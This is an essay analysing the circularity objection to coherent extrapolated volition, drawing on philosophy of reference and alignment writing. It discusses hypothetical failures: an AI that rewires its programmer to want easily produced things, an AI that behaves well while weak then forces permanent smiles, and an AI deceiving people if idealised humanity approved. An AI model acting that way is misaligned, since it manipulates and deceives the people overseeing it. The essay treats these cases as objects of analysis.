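# The circularity objection to coherent extrapolated volition

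## The proposal and the charge against it

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a proposal about what goal to give an artificial intelligence far more capable than any person. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), published it in 2004. Programmers would have the AI work out what people would collectively want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish to be, and then act on that instead of on a list of moral rules. The circularity objection is that the plan assumes what it sets out to find. People recognise good values by standards such as love and humour, but those standards come from the same human brains that the AI has to learn from.

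The objection conflates several complaints of very different strength, though its brevity makes it sound decisive. To separate them, we need to know fairly exactly what the AI would do.

### From a request to a volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) begins with a man named Fred and two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A because he guesses it is there, but it is in box B. Few people would say that a friend who knows this helps Fred by handing him box A, since he chose it only because he thought it held the diamond. Yudkowsky calls Fred's choice of box A his "decision" and uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B all along.

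Fred wants a particular box as a means to getting the diamond, which within the story he wants for its own sake. Something a person wants for its own sake is a terminal value. (A real Fred would probably want the diamond for money or admiration, so finding his terminal values would require asking why he wanted those.) This is an easy case because learning about the boxes changes which box Fred chooses but not his end. In Yudkowsky's hard case, Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers, and the question is what code he would want a benevolent AI to run. To answer it, Fred would need years of education and views on moral questions he does not yet know how to ask, and different educations might lead him to write different AIs. Yet the present Fred already has some relevant wishes. For example, he would not want anyone to build a machine that turned the solar system into paperclips.

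Idealisation is the step from what a person wants now to what that person would want under better conditions. Yudkowsky describes it in the 2004 text through a series of clauses. "Knew more" covers the example of the boxes. "Thought faster" covers someone who plans to fetch a banana with an elaborate rig of ropes and sticks, but who would see and prefer a simpler way after another week of thought. Yudkowsky extends this clause to include thinking better. "Were more the people we wished we were" covers conflict within a person. Fred has decided to kill Steve, and explains that Steve hurts people and somebody must stop him. In fact Fred hates Steve, and the explanation is a rationalisation. But Fred also believes that hatred is never a reason to kill, and he hopes one day to be free of it. A Fred with less hatred would reject the plan in horror, so Yudkowsky does not count the killing as part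 of Fred's volition. "Had grown up farther together" adds the influence of other people, because nobody's views would develop in the same way alone in a padded cell.

Steve's case requires a different kind of correction from the diamond's. Something has to settle that Fred's hope to be rid of his hatred outranks the hatred, and checking facts, such as which box holds the diamond, can't settle that. Yudkowsky takes the ranking from what Fred wishes he were like. Here the procedure for finding human standards begins to rely on a human standard.

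The procedure starts with a model of each person's mind, detailed enough to estimate how the clauses would change it. In principle, Yudkowsky explains, the AI would be approximating the result of an actual intervention: put new knowledge into your head, have you think for a year, see what you believe after fifty more years of growing up. He wants approximating the answer to be "a question of simple fact". The output is a range of possibilities. He proposes to measure how unpredictable each extrapolated wish is (its spread), how much it contradicts itself (its muddle), and how hard it would be to explain to the person's present self (its distance). Where many people's extrapolated wishes strongly agree, the AI acts on them, and it needs less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Where the wishes are too chaotic, it leaves the matter open or shuts down. Yudkowsky accepts that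 humanity might want nothing coherent. He also regards the arrangement as an initial dynamic, a first procedure that programmers write and that its own result may replace.

An AI in this position is a learner, meaning a system that has to recover human values from evidence about human brains and behaviour. Any learner needs some way to tell values from everything else it finds. *Superintelligence 21*, a reading guide to the chapter on value learning in Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, states that if an AI is to learn values from experience, its makers must define, at least implicitly, a criterion for what is valuable. A reference criterion is a standard that specifies which values the learner should find or is used to judge whether it has found them. The candidate criteria that matter here are love and humour.

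### Love, laughter and a human brain

In a section titled "Caring about Volition", Yudkowsky answers some readers who asked why anyone should care about extrapolated volitions. He argues that CEV works through the same psychology that leads people to care about anything, including "love, laughter, life, fairness, fun". He tells readers that whatever they say matters most, "it's your brain, a human brain, that produced that statement". He adds that moral statements, like everything else, have physical causes, and that this doesn't diminish their force or the importance of what they name.

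Yudkowsky gives the same answer to a reader who thinks other people are rotten and expects their extrapolated wishes to be no better. He argues that the reader must be comparing people with something nicer, and that a human mind conceived it, so humanity already has the material for a better standard and the task is to extract it. The judgement that compassion is better than hatred is also a human one, and Yudkowsky would rather have the procedure work from people's ability to make such judgements than build in compassion from the start, based on his own guess at the verdict. To a correspondent worried about inalienable rights, he replies that the AI must ask people about them, because the perception of such a right "isn't recorded anywhere else an FAI can find it" (FAI is short for Friendly AI).

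Yudkowsky treats the human origin of our standards as a reason to trust the procedure, because it already includes any standard a critic might use to judge it. A critic can draw the opposite conclusion, since if every standard comes from the brains under study, there is no independent standard for deciding what the learner should look for or whether it has found it.

### The charge in numbered premises

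Laid out as an argument, the charge has four premises and a conclusion.

1. To carry out CEV, the learner must recover people's terminal values from their brains.
2. To pick those values out from everything else in a brain, it needs a reference criterion.
3. The criteria on offer, love and humour among them, come from those same brains.
4. A criterion cannot specify or vindicate its own source.
5. So the proposal specifies nothing.

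The first premise has good support in Yudkowsky's own writing. In 2004 he complained that a programmer who gives an AI ten commandments leaves out the hundreds of other drives in human psychology. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, his later restatement for the technical explanation site Arbital, cites the philosopher William Frankena's list of things good in themselves. The list includes life, consciousness, health, pleasure and some 25 further items, and Yudkowsky thinks only an analysis of human minds could complete it. However, CEV's output is what people would want done, which a learner might predict without compiling an inventory of values. It could hardly handle the case of Fred and Steve that way, because there it has to tell an urge from an ideal.

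Defenders of CEV can grant the second premise, and they insist on it. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, a companion page on what the word "right" means, warns that nobody can simply tell an AI to compute what is right. The programmers must give it a question that it can compute, and the word "right" alone does not specify one.

A moral realist, who thinks that moral truths hold whatever anyone believes, might reject the third premise. Yudkowsky leaves room for moral realism, because if some chain of moral reasoning is so evident that every open-minded human must follow it, the extrapolated humans will follow it too. The premise still holds if it is about how the programmers learn moral truths rather than where those truths ultimately come from, because even a truth that doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs reaches the programmers through someone's mind.

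The argument depends mainly on its fourth premise, which combines two claims that need separate defence. The first, that a product cannot specify what produced it, is false as a general rule, because programs known as quines print their own source code in full. The second, that a product cannot vindicate what produced it, is more plausible, since a witness who swears that he is honest gives the court little evidence of his honesty by doing so. The conclusion that CEV specifies nothing depends on the first claim, but most of the argument's intuitive appeal comes from the second.

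### When a circle is vicious

A definition can refer to itself and still work. A programmer can define the factorial of a number n as n times the factorial of n − 1, and add that the factorial of 0 is 1. To compute the factorial of 5, the program computes the factorial of 4, then 3, and so on down to 0, whose value is given. Without the line about 0, called the base case, the program would keep calling itself until the machine ran out of memory.

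A circular procedure can also run smoothly and still be worthless. Suppose a test compares a program's output with a stored correct answer, and somebody sets it to replace the stored answer with the program's latest output before each comparison. The test then always passes, even when the output is wrong.

A circle is vicious in two cases: when the procedure cannot start, and when every answer passes. The equation x = x/2 + 1 has the unknown on both sides, yet only 2 satisfies it, and applying the right-hand side repeatedly from 10 gives 6, 4, 3, 2.5 and so on toward 2. By contrast, no number satisfies x = x + 1, and every number satisfies x = x. Anyone who alleges a vicious circle in CEV has to show that CEV resembles one of the last two equations.

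Yudkowsky recognized the danger of a procedure that cannot start. A correspondent asked whether he was pursuing CEV because his moral philosophy told him to want what everyone else wants. He replied, "Where would be the base-case recursion?" If everybody wanted only what everybody else wanted, nobody would want anything in particular. He also admitted that the AI must predict what people will value while its own actions help to shape those values, and he was still working on an order of evaluation that would keep this loop from becoming an infinite recursion.

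*An overall schema for the friendly AI problems* warns that too many answers may pass when a process stops once it approves of its own result. If such a process goes wrong, it will probably end in a state that is stable by its own standards but not at all nice. A nasty CEV would likewise be coherent and have no desire to extrapolate further, so those two properties are no evidence that a result is good. Errors can also make it easier for a process to settle. A process trying to reconcile, say, the preservation of cultures with individual freedom has a much easier time if it mistakenly drops one of the two, and once it has settled it stays there. The argument shows that a bad answer could pass as well as a good one, though not that every answer would, so self-approval is a weak test.

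### Five things "circular" can mean

The circularity objection can concern what CEV's criteria mean, how values are recovered from brains, how those values are idealised, how the result is justified, or how it is tested. In each case the question is different, and so is what would make the circularity vicious.

| Reading | Question | What a vicious circle would look like |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | Do "love" and "funny" pick out anything definite for the learner if their explanation leads back to human responses? | Any feeling at all could count as love |
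| Recovery | Do the facts about a brain and its behaviour settle which of its states are values? | Every set of values fits the same brain |
| Idealisation | Can the learner work out what a wiser person would want if "wiser" is itself a human standard? | It needs a wiser person's verdict before it can describe a wiser person |
| Justification | Does human approval give any reason to think human values right? | Any creature's values win that creature's approval |
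| Testing | Can people check the learner's answer with the judgement it learned from? | A wrong answer passes because the checkers share the error |

Humour shows how different these are. A learner might know exactly what people mean by "funny" and still be unable to tell whether a particular man is laughing from amusement or from nerves. It might get that right and not know whether a cruel joke would still amuse the man he wishes he were. Even if it knew that too, a being without a sense of humour could ask why jokes should matter, and nothing the learner knows about the man would answer the question. The people who check the learner's report may also be poor judges of the kind of joke it got wrong.

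A reply that works against one complaint may therefore fail against another. Problems with meaning, recovery or idealisation would prevent the learner from reaching a definite answer. If the only problem is justification, the learner can reach an answer, but its authority is in dispute. A problem with testing is a very serious practical problem even if the answer is correct, because nobody could know that it was.

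### Who made the charge

Parts of the charge are as old as CEV or older. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard had criticised the Singularity Institute's earlier guidelines for Friendly AI. One defence of those guidelines was that they concerned minds that derive their own values. Hibbard replied, as he records in *SIAI critique*, that values can only come from other values. This comes close to the demand for a base case, because a mind that starts with no values has nothing to derive them from. CEV meets the demand by starting from the values people already have.

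In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, Hibbard (2005) credited the new theory with removing an ambiguity in the earlier guidelines, which had used words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" without defining them. He had other objections, including to the theory's disregard of politics before the arrival of superhuman AI. Because he was a critic of the theory, his verdict on the ambiguity counts somewhat against reading the circularity objection as one about meaning. However, he was judging whether the theory still relied on undefined moral words, not whether "love" has a definite sense for a machine.

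Phil Goetz made the clearest early statement of the charge in comments under Yudkowsky's blog post *Mirrors and Paintings*. The post's rerun notice dates it to 23 August 2008 and repeats a summary of CEV as teaching a computer to look at human brains and deduce morality from them. Goetz observed that people assume they are better than pebble-sorters, imaginary creatures whose whole morality concerns heaps of pebbles, and yet "any argument we make presumes the values we are trying to conclude". He did not think anyone could defend a framework of ideas from inside that framework, and he concluded that CEV was not the most right thing to do.

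Goetz's charge is about justification. He worries that people could find their own values, admire them, and be no better placed than the pebble-sorters who admire theirs. He does not suggest that a learner would fail to find human values or that the words for them lack content, and he does not mention love or humour. Yudkowsky lists love and laughter, but as examples of what people treasure, not as criteria for a learner to apply. The numbered argument above is thus a reconstruction. It joins Goetz's complaint to Yudkowsky's remark about the brain behind every statement of what matters, and extends the complaint from defending values to finding them. This extension makes the charge interesting to someone who wants to build such a system, but Goetz supplies no argument for it.

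### How CEV stands now

Yudkowsky was the first to call the proposal out of date. He opened the 2004 essay by predicting that it should not become badly obsolete until late June, then added in an update that this had taken two days. He had confused two purposes for CEV, as a first procedure for finding out what people want and as a lasting arrangement for people to live under. He decided that the rules about how much agreement an action requires belonged to the lasting arrangement, but he left the original version in the text. He also said he might scrap the whole idea in 2005.

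He kept it, with changes. On the later Arbital page, the AI does what existing people would want if they knew everything the AI knew, could think as fast as it does and consider all the arguments, and knew themselves perfectly, with better self-control or power to modify themselves. Self-knowledge and self-control replace "the people we wished we were". He concedes that this raises the question of which parts of the self should control which others, the same problem as in the Fred and Steve example. He also concedes that CEV "involves recursion" and that even a phrase such as "know more" seems value-laden. He suggests first building an AI that can learn what people mean by an instruction, and only then instructing it to carry out CEV. The first advanced AI should do some limited task, and its builders might agree in advance to use CEV for a second.

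A note that Yudkowsky added in 2023 is more pessimistic. Thomas Cederborg had found a flaw in one way of combining people's wishes, a negotiation in which a randomly chosen party becomes dictator if there is no agreement. If one person in a hundred sincerely wants a hell for everyone else, and hell is a hundred times as bad as heaven is good, that one per cent could demand the entire future in exchange for doing no harm. Yudkowsky agreed, and wrote that anyone who could not reliably spot such a flaw, perhaps himself included, was not fit to implement CEV. He thought it "probably wasn't a good move for baseline humans to try implementing" in any case. The flaw is separate from the circularity objection, but it bears on testing because Yudkowsky's own page had mentioned the method with approval despite its serious error.

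Other recent work questions whether there is anything for the learner to find. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) denies that people build their ethics on a shared human core and calls the CEV framing not very useful. *Societal and technological progress* (2025) objects to the idea of something "true and deep" waiting to be discovered, and would ask "How can we live together?" instead of how to align AI with human values. This objection is more radical than circularity, because someone making the circularity charge can accept that people have terminal values and doubt only that a learner could specify or defend them by human standards. If there is no common core, humankind as a whole has no terminal values, though each person might still have their own for a learner to recover.

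The closest recent argument to the circularity charge is in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026), which describes CEV as "volitional all the way down", meaning that what humanity would want still determines which answers are correct. The paper proposes a floor of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules, arguing that almost any set of goals needs these to succeed. CEV itself presupposes accuracy and competence when it speaks of knowing more and thinking faster, and people can check those two against the outside world today. The proposals differ on honesty, since an AI running CEV would deceive people if idealised humanity endorsed some benevolent deception, while an AI held to the floor would not. The floor only partly answers the circularity charge, because it offers, in the paper's own terms, an objectivity of means and not of ends. It can require a learner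 to be accurate about what people find funny, but *Position* defers to pluralism on whether humour is worth having, which is a question about ends.

In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) propose letting people choose the ideals they are to live by. The group, which includes members at Oxford, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and elsewhere, wants AI systems that actively support human flourishing as well as avoiding harm, without imposing any single idealised picture of the good life. Users and communities would decide what a system should pursue on their behalf. A user may, for instance, authorise a system to help bring immediate actions into line with higher-order goals. Fred could ask for this help with his hatred of Steve. The judgement that the hatred should go would then come from Fred as he is, through an actual request, rather than from an AI's model of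 the man he would like to be.

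## Pointing at love and humour without defining them

Fred can ask for help with his hatred of Steve without defining hatred. He can mention the feeling he gets whenever Steve walks into the room, and the listener will know which feeling he means. Describing a target means listing features by which a searcher could recognise it, whereas pointing at it means giving the searcher some connection to it, such as an example or a place to look, and leaving them to discover its features.

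The circularity objection, as a complaint about meaning, doesn't account for pointing. It depends on the assumptions that programmers must describe love and humour before a learner can look for them, and that a full description exists only inside the brains the learner has to study. The learner could then never start. But if pointing is enough, programmers can have a learner look for something they don't understand themselves.

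### Why point at brains at all

In the 2004 essay, Yudkowsky uses some simple algebra to argue against the obvious alternative, which is to write the values down. Suppose a utility function U(x), which scores every possible outcome x, captured what people care about, and was the sum of components U1(x) + U2(x) + U3(x) and so on, one for each drive in human psychology. He counts up to U245 for illustration. The ten commandments he complained of would transfer rough copies of ten components at most, V1 to V10. The copies wouldn't match the originals everywhere, but the bigger fault is that U11 to U245 would be missing.

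An AI that maximises a score will give up any amount of something that doesn't count towards it for a tiny gain in something that does. If a list of ten values includes safety but leaves out liberty, the AI can raise its score slightly by locking everyone indoors, and the loss of liberty won't lower it. Yudkowsky doubts that people who propose such lists would transfer even ten drives. They would usually give the AI ten moral sentences that sound right to someone who already has the emotions behind them, and an AI without those emotions would have no commonsense way to interpret them.

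He concedes that human psychology doesn't run on a utility function. The argument still holds, because it assumes only that people care about more things than anyone can list, and even a longer list would leave out whatever its writers didn't think of.

*Moral Error and Moral Disagreement*, one of Yudkowsky's later essays on what moral words mean, compares a person's morality to a short program with a very long output. Its example is a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. This one has six states and two symbols, and it writes about 4.64 × 10^1439 ones before it halts. Nobody could copy out that many ones, but the program fits in a table of twelve entries, and anyone who can point to the table has specified the output exactly. Pointing at brains is an attempt to specify morality in the same way, by identifying the program instead of listing its output.

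Whether human values have a compact program behind them is an open question. Paul de Font-Reaulx, in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025), argues that they have a generative structure. He notes that people care about far more than their actions can demonstrate, so an AI has to predict the rest from a limited sample. If he is wrong and values are unrelated to each other, brains are still the best place to look for them, but a learner could not infer the values it hasn't seen from those it has.

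### The metre bar and the glass of water

Philosophers of language have worked out in some detail how people can refer to something before they can define it. A common example is the bar in Paris that once served as the standard metre. Ludwig Wittgenstein remarked that the bar is the only thing nobody can describe as either a metre long or not a metre long. Saul Kripke thought he must be wrong, since the bar has some length, perhaps 39.37 inches.

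In *How to Measure the Standard Metre*, Nathan Salmon (1988) quotes at length Kripke's account of how someone could introduce the metre as a unit. The person chooses a stick S and a time t0, and stipulates that "one metre" names the length S has at t0. This fixes the reference of "one metre" without giving its meaning. If the phrase meant "the length of S at t0", S could not have failed to be a metre long at t0. But somebody could have heated S beforehand, making it longer than a metre at t0. The stick picks out the length, so the person needs no prior definition of it, and "one metre" goes on naming that length whatever happens to the stick.

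Kripke also held that the person who sets up the unit knows, without investigating anything, that S is one metre long. Salmon disagrees, because someone who has heard of the stick but never seen it could make the same stipulation with a wildly mistaken idea of its length, or none. To know of that particular length that S has it, the person must look at the stick or hear from someone who has. Salmon reports that Kripke later admitted, in unpublished lectures in 1986, that the stick was not a pure case of fixing reference by description.

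The programmers of CEV can stipulate that the target is whatever plays a certain part in human brains, and still be badly wrong about what that is. The learner has to examine human brains to find out. A criterion that comes from the brain can therefore direct a learner to the brain without specifying what the learner will find there.

A length is easy to pick out, though, because saying "that length" while pointing at a stick already rules out its weight and colour. Hilary Putnam's example of water is closer to the learner's task. He imagined a planet, Twin Earth, with a liquid that has all the familiar surface properties of water but isn't H2O. *Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms* (2021) reports that the standard intuition among philosophers of language has been that this liquid is not water, even though it fits the description competent speakers have in mind. Putnam held that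 this was already true in 1750, when nobody on either planet could have distinguished the two liquids chemically.

The reference of "water" must then depend on something besides the description in speakers' heads, and Putnam proposes a sample. In a passage reprinted in *The Pragmatism Reader*, he points to a glass and says that this liquid is called water. The gesture presupposes that the stuff in the glass is the same liquid as most of what other people call water. If it is, "water" applies to whatever is the same liquid as the sample. Chemists can find out later what makes something the same liquid, and most speakers never need to know. Putnam called this a division of linguistic labour. In an example from the New Statesman (2025), a person who can't tell a chanterelle from a porcini still refers to the right fungus, because enthusiasts can tell them apart. In the same way, an AI that has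 never laughed could get the reference of "funny" from people who have.

### Following an instruction about jokes

For the learner, human brains replace the glass of water. Suppose it is told to find whatever these people respond to when they laugh at jokes. The philosopher Jody Azzouni notes that when a sample consists of events, such as instances of a set of symptoms, speakers more often refer to the kind that the events' causes belong to. Doctors can name a disease from its symptoms before anyone has seen the germ, and laughter can serve as a symptom in the same way.

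The learner takes as input records of what people saw and heard, what their brains were doing, and whether they then laughed. Yudkowsky allows the brain data to be anything from a complete readout of a brain to an approximate model of a mind. The learner also needs cases in which the same people heard something and didn't laugh. It looks for what the cases with laughter share and the others lack, and returns a model that predicts whether a new remark will amuse a particular hearer. The learner doesn't need to be given a theory of humour, though a psychologist might extract one from the model.

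| Part of the instruction | What it gives the learner | What it presupposes about humour |
|---|---|---|
| "these people" | A set of individuals to study | Nothing |
| "laugh" | A sound and a movement that instruments can detect | Nothing |
| "at jokes" | A way to leave out tickling, nerves and politeness | That somebody can tell a joke when they hear one |
| "whatever they respond to" | A target among the many causes of each laugh | That one of those causes is the intended one |

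The words "at jokes" do rely on human judgement, because someone with a sense of humour has to sort the examples. This is harmless, because people can use their sense of humour without defining humour, just as a cashier can add up a bill without defining a number. Their verdicts on a thousand remarks serve as the base case does in the factorial program, and the learner must extend them to remarks nobody has sorted. Love would need a longer record, since it has no sign as brief and audible as a laugh, and possessiveness can look much like it for years.

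The word "whatever" is harder to justify. A learner can connect itself to Fred in many ways, most of them useless. Yudkowsky notes that a programmer could use the name "volition-extrapolating dynamic" for a process that imagines a potted plant in Fred's place and decodes the waving of its leaves. The instruction has to identify the right cause of Fred's laughter, and the sample alone may not be enough to do that.

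### Tiny smiley faces

In 2001 Bill Hibbard proposed building simple machines that learn to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, then wiring what they had learned into more intelligent machines as their basic emotional values. Yudkowsky objected that such an AI would tile the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard replied indignantly that a superintelligence would surely not fail to make a distinction that people make easily.

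Yudkowsky answers in *Magical Categories* that the AI could tell a human smile from a molecular smiley face, since two pictures differ if even one pixel does, but could still put both in the same category. He imagines training data with three smiles marked positive, and some frowns, cats, a boat and a car marked negative. Later the AI meets a fourth smile and two molecular smiley faces. A rule that accepts only the human smile and a rule that also accepts the smiley faces both fit all the training labels.

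The number of such rules is enormous. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images, and the number of ways to divide them into positive and negative is 2 raised to that number. No feasible set of examples can rule out all but one. Which rule the learner picks depends on its inductive bias, its built-in tendency to generalise in some ways rather than others. Yudkowsky illustrates how this can go wrong with a story that he admits may not be true. Researchers trained a network to spot camouflaged tanks, and it classified a hundred new photographs correctly, but it did no better than chance in the Pentagon's tests. It had learned to recognise clouds, because all the tank pictures were taken on cloudy days.

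For familiar cases, the problem has turned out to be less severe than counting possible rules suggests. Readers who returned to the essay in the 2020s pointed out that if you ask a language model, its reply will be that molecular smiley faces are not what anyone wanted. Others answered that this shows only that the model can predict which reply people will rate highly, and that what it would do with real power is a separate matter. They are right about the danger, but the evidence favours pointing as a way to convey meaning, because a learner trained on a vast sample of human writing has picked up the intended category without anyone defining it.

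Labelled examples can fail to cover unfamiliar cases. Yudkowsky's example is Terri Schiavo, a brain-damaged American woman whose life support became the subject of a long legal fight. Pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece could not teach an AI whether switching off her life support was murder. Nobody in ancient Greece was on life support, so considerations about it played no part in how the pictures were labelled. This is a good reason for CEV to point at brains rather than labelled examples, because a model of the people who did the labelling might show how they would think about a new case.

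Hibbard's plan would have failed even if the AI had a perfect concept of a smile, because the plan built in smiles as the AI's goal, and a smile is a symptom of happiness. The AI would behave well while it was weak, since it could get smiles only by pleasing its programmers. Later it would wire human faces into permanent smiles.

### The qua problem

Philosophers met the same difficulty in the theory of reference and named it the qua problem, from the Latin for "as". Michael Devitt and Kim Sterelny illustrated it with an echidna, a spiny egg-laying mammal. Suppose someone points at one and gives its kind a name. The animal is an echidna, but it is also a monotreme, a mammal and a vertebrate, so we need to explain why the name applies to echidnas and not to all vertebrates. According to *Why the qua Problem has not Been Dissolved*, Sterelny also asked in his original 1983 paper what settles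 whether the speaker is naming an individual or a property, and if an individual, which one.

A popular solution is to add a description. The speaker thinks "that animal species", which rules out the vertebrates and the animal's spines. Jaakko Reinikainen objects in *Defending the pure causal-historical theory of reference fixing for natural kind terms* (2024) that "animal species" is itself a term whose reference somebody had to fix. If fixing a reference always takes a true description, it is hard to see where the first descriptions came from. This is a general form of the circularity charge, which applies to all language and not only to CEV. Since people do manage to talk about cats, it must be possible to fix some references without a description.

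Reinikainen suggests that a name attaches to the property that explains most of what prompted the speaker to use it, so the structure of the world partly determines what the name refers to. Being a cat explains why the animal in front of the speaker has whiskers, hunts and is (arguably) cute, and why these features occur together. Having whiskers doesn't explain why it is a cat, and being a mammal explains too few of its features. He adds that children learn "dog" before "animal" and find it more natural to sort new objects at the level of "dog". He limits his claim to observable natural kinds such as elephants, gold and water, and generally excludes highly theoretical terms like "electron".

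Putnam gave human interests a larger role. In *Is Semantics Possible* (1970), he described natural kinds as classes of things "that we regard as of explanatory importance". He later thought that whether silicon-based "tigers" on Mars would count as tigers depends on context.

The dispute matters for humour because nobody knows which case humour resembles. If a single brain mechanism explains why people laugh at a remark, repeat it to friends and want to hear another, a learner could settle on that mechanism much as speakers settled on cats. If amusement is several mechanisms that people group together because they enjoy them all, the learner couldn't find that grouping in the brain's causal structure. It would have to group them as people do, so it would need some knowledge of human interests before it could learn this one.

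This brings back a circle, but not obviously a vicious one. The learner can start from a rough grouping, use it to build a better model of the people, and ask how those people would correct the grouping. Yudkowsky expects something similar for volition as a whole. He says programmers must construct a satisfactory definition of volition to extrapolate a better one, and he allows that different starting definitions might lead to different stable results or might all converge. If they don't converge, the programmers' choice of starting point partly decides the outcome, which would be a serious fault in a procedure meant to leave the decision to humanity. However, the procedure would still exclude most answers, including a potted plant.

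### When there is nothing at the end of the pointer

People can point to samples of water because water exists, but some things they value may not exist. In *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, asks what an AI should do for someone who values the happiness of ghosts. This person wants ghosts to be happy and wouldn't be satisfied with only believing that they are.

Wentworth models a person as an agent with a model of the world. Most of the variables in that model are latent, meaning that the agent infers them and never observes them directly. Trees, cars and other people's feelings are all latent, while the raw data are light reaching the eyes and vibrations reaching the ears. The agent acts on its estimates of the latent variables, but its utility depends on their true values. The pointers problem is to work out which things in the world, if any, correspond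 to these variables, and what "correspond" means.

An AI that ignores the problem may learn the estimates instead. In Wentworth's example, the AI shows people pictures from possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. People rank a world low if its news shows mass graves, but don't notice a genocide that the pictures leave out. The AI concludes that they prefer genocides to stay out of the news. Using the person's own model of the world doesn't solve this, because that model may be wrong. If the AI uses its own better model, that model may not contain the variables the person cares about.

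Love raises this problem more sharply than jokes do. A woman who wants her husband to love her wants real love, not a convincing performance, and she may never be certain which she has. Whether he loves her is a latent variable in her picture of him. Wentworth thinks some latent variables match real patterns. Even an alien could recognise trees, because examining one tree helps to predict the next. Love probably matches a real pattern too, because it helps to predict what people will do for each other over decades. If part of what the woman means by love is that fate chose the two of them for each other, that part, like the ghosts, matches no real pattern.

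This is a different failure from circularity. The word "phlogiston" failed because there was no such substance, even though its users did not explain it circularly. A learner that looks for love and finds only some of what people had in mind has discovered something about love, but it then has to decide what to do for people whose wishes rest on a mistake. *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021), a follow-up to Wentworth's essay, warns that even an AI with a flawless model of human judgement could search for options that look good to people, which are not always good.

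### Fixed and moving pointers

A pointer to human values must also specify whether it refers to what people value at a particular time or to whatever they value when the AI later checks. In *Morality as Fixed Computation* (2008), Yudkowsky shows what can go wrong with the second option by imagining an AI with the goal "Do what I want". The AI scores one point for each unit of something the programmer weakly desires, two for each unit of something the programmer strongly desires, and nothing for anything else. If what the programmer wants is hard to obtain, the AI does best by changing the programmer to strongly want something else, such as iron atoms, and then producing a great many of them.

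Yudkowsky thinks patches are hopeless. If the AI ignores how strongly the programmer wants things, it still gains by making him want something that is certain to be available. If the rules forbid it to modify him at all, it can't talk to him, because talking to people modifies them. If the rules forbid only particular methods of modifying him, the AI has a reason to look for others.

He compares the two kinds of pointer to two calculators. When someone presses 2, + and 3, an ordinary calculator calculates 2 + 3, while the other calculates what it will itself display. Any answer the second one displays is correct, just as every number satisfies the equation x = x. A pointer that moves under the AI's influence therefore does make the circle vicious.

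Kripke's stipulation fixes the metre as the length the bar S had at t0, so later changes to S don't change what a metre is. If "metre" had meant whatever length the bar has today, a cloth merchant who kept the bar could have sold more metres from the same roll by cooling the bar. Likewise, an AI whose goal points to a record of people's brains at a given date gains nothing by altering the people afterwards.

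A fixed pointer might preserve the mistakes of its time, and Yudkowsky wants room for moral growth. In the 2004 essay he recalls how recently black Americans had to ride in the back of the bus, and wonders whether people today will look like barbarians in a few years. His solution in 2008 is to fix the question and leave the answer open. Moral arguments may change a person's terminal values, and even their view of what counts as a moral argument, but all these changes grow out of a particular starting point. The question is about saving people from harm, having more fun, telling the funniest jokes and about a thousand other things, not about what anyone will end up approving of.

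CEV follows this pattern only in part. Calculating how present people would develop gives the AI no reason to change them. But when CEV leaves a matter open, real people will decide it in a world the AI has already influenced, so the pointer moves again. This is one place where the order of evaluation, which Yudkowsky had not yet worked out, would matter.

### Meno's question

Yudkowsky then supposes that the ordinary calculator is trying to build an AI that will give the right answers, but has no access to its own transistors and can't print out the question it computes. It can only direct the AI to look at the calculator and find the question there. People are in much the same position if they can judge particular cases of love or humour but can't state the standard they use.

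Plato's dialogue *Meno* contains an argument that such a search is impossible. Meno asks Socrates how he can look for virtue when he doesn't know what it is, and how he would recognise it if he found it. Socrates restates the puzzle as a dilemma: nobody needs to search for what they already know, and nobody can search for what they don't know, because they don't know what to look for. Plato's response was that the soul already has the knowledge and only needs to recollect it.

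The standard reply today is that knowing enough to direct a search is different from knowing its result. A detective can look for whoever stole the silver without knowing who that is. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about CEV when he writes, "One cannot bootstrap from a vacuum". The initial dynamic has to be well defined as a piece of engineering and good enough to answer very complex questions, but it doesn't have to be perfect, since one of those questions is what should replace it.

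Partial knowledge can also be partly false. *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* describes a man, Bob, who rejects his religious upbringing as a source of moral views. His upbringing still tips the balance when he weighs up abortion, without his noticing, and he reports the outcome as his considered judgement. A learner that took Bob's reports as the definition of his values would copy the error. If it took them as evidence about the process that produces them, it might find the error, but it would have to know which influences Bob regards as legitimate.

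Meno's other question, about recognising the answer, is harder to dismiss. People can often recognise a wrong answer that their explanations didn't exclude. Hibbard saw at once that a molecular smiley face was not what he had meant, although nothing in his proposal ruled it out. But a critic had shown him the example before anyone had built the machine.

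## What "funny" and "love" mean when the definition runs in a circle

Hibbard could reject the molecular smiley face because he knew what happiness was, though he had never defined it. A definition could help a learner that lacks this knowledge, since it also covers cases that nobody thought to show the learner. Philosophers of value say that a thing is funny if and only if it merits amusement. But amusement seems to be nothing more than finding something funny, so the learner would have to understand each word already to learn the other.

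Many of the philosophers who use this definition know that it is circular but think people learn something from it anyway. It is less clear whether a machine would learn anything from it.

### Describing amusement

The definition belongs to the fitting-attitude theories, which explain a value by the human response that suits it. For example, they define the admirable as what merits admiration. Such theories treat "funny" as a response-dependent concept, which means they explain it by the response that funny things cause or deserve. Pettit (2005), in *Response-Dependence Theories*, credits the term to Mark Johnston, who introduced it in 1989 for concepts such as red. A thing is red if and only if it would look red under normal conditions, and we don't need an experiment to know that this equivalence holds.

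A theory of this kind is circular unless it can describe the response it appeals to without using the value concept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitting Attitude Theories of Value* gives desire as an example. If desiring something involves thinking it good, then explaining the good as what it is fitting to desire is circular. Bykvist (2009), in *No good fit*, calls it an old complaint that the whole approach is bound to be circular.

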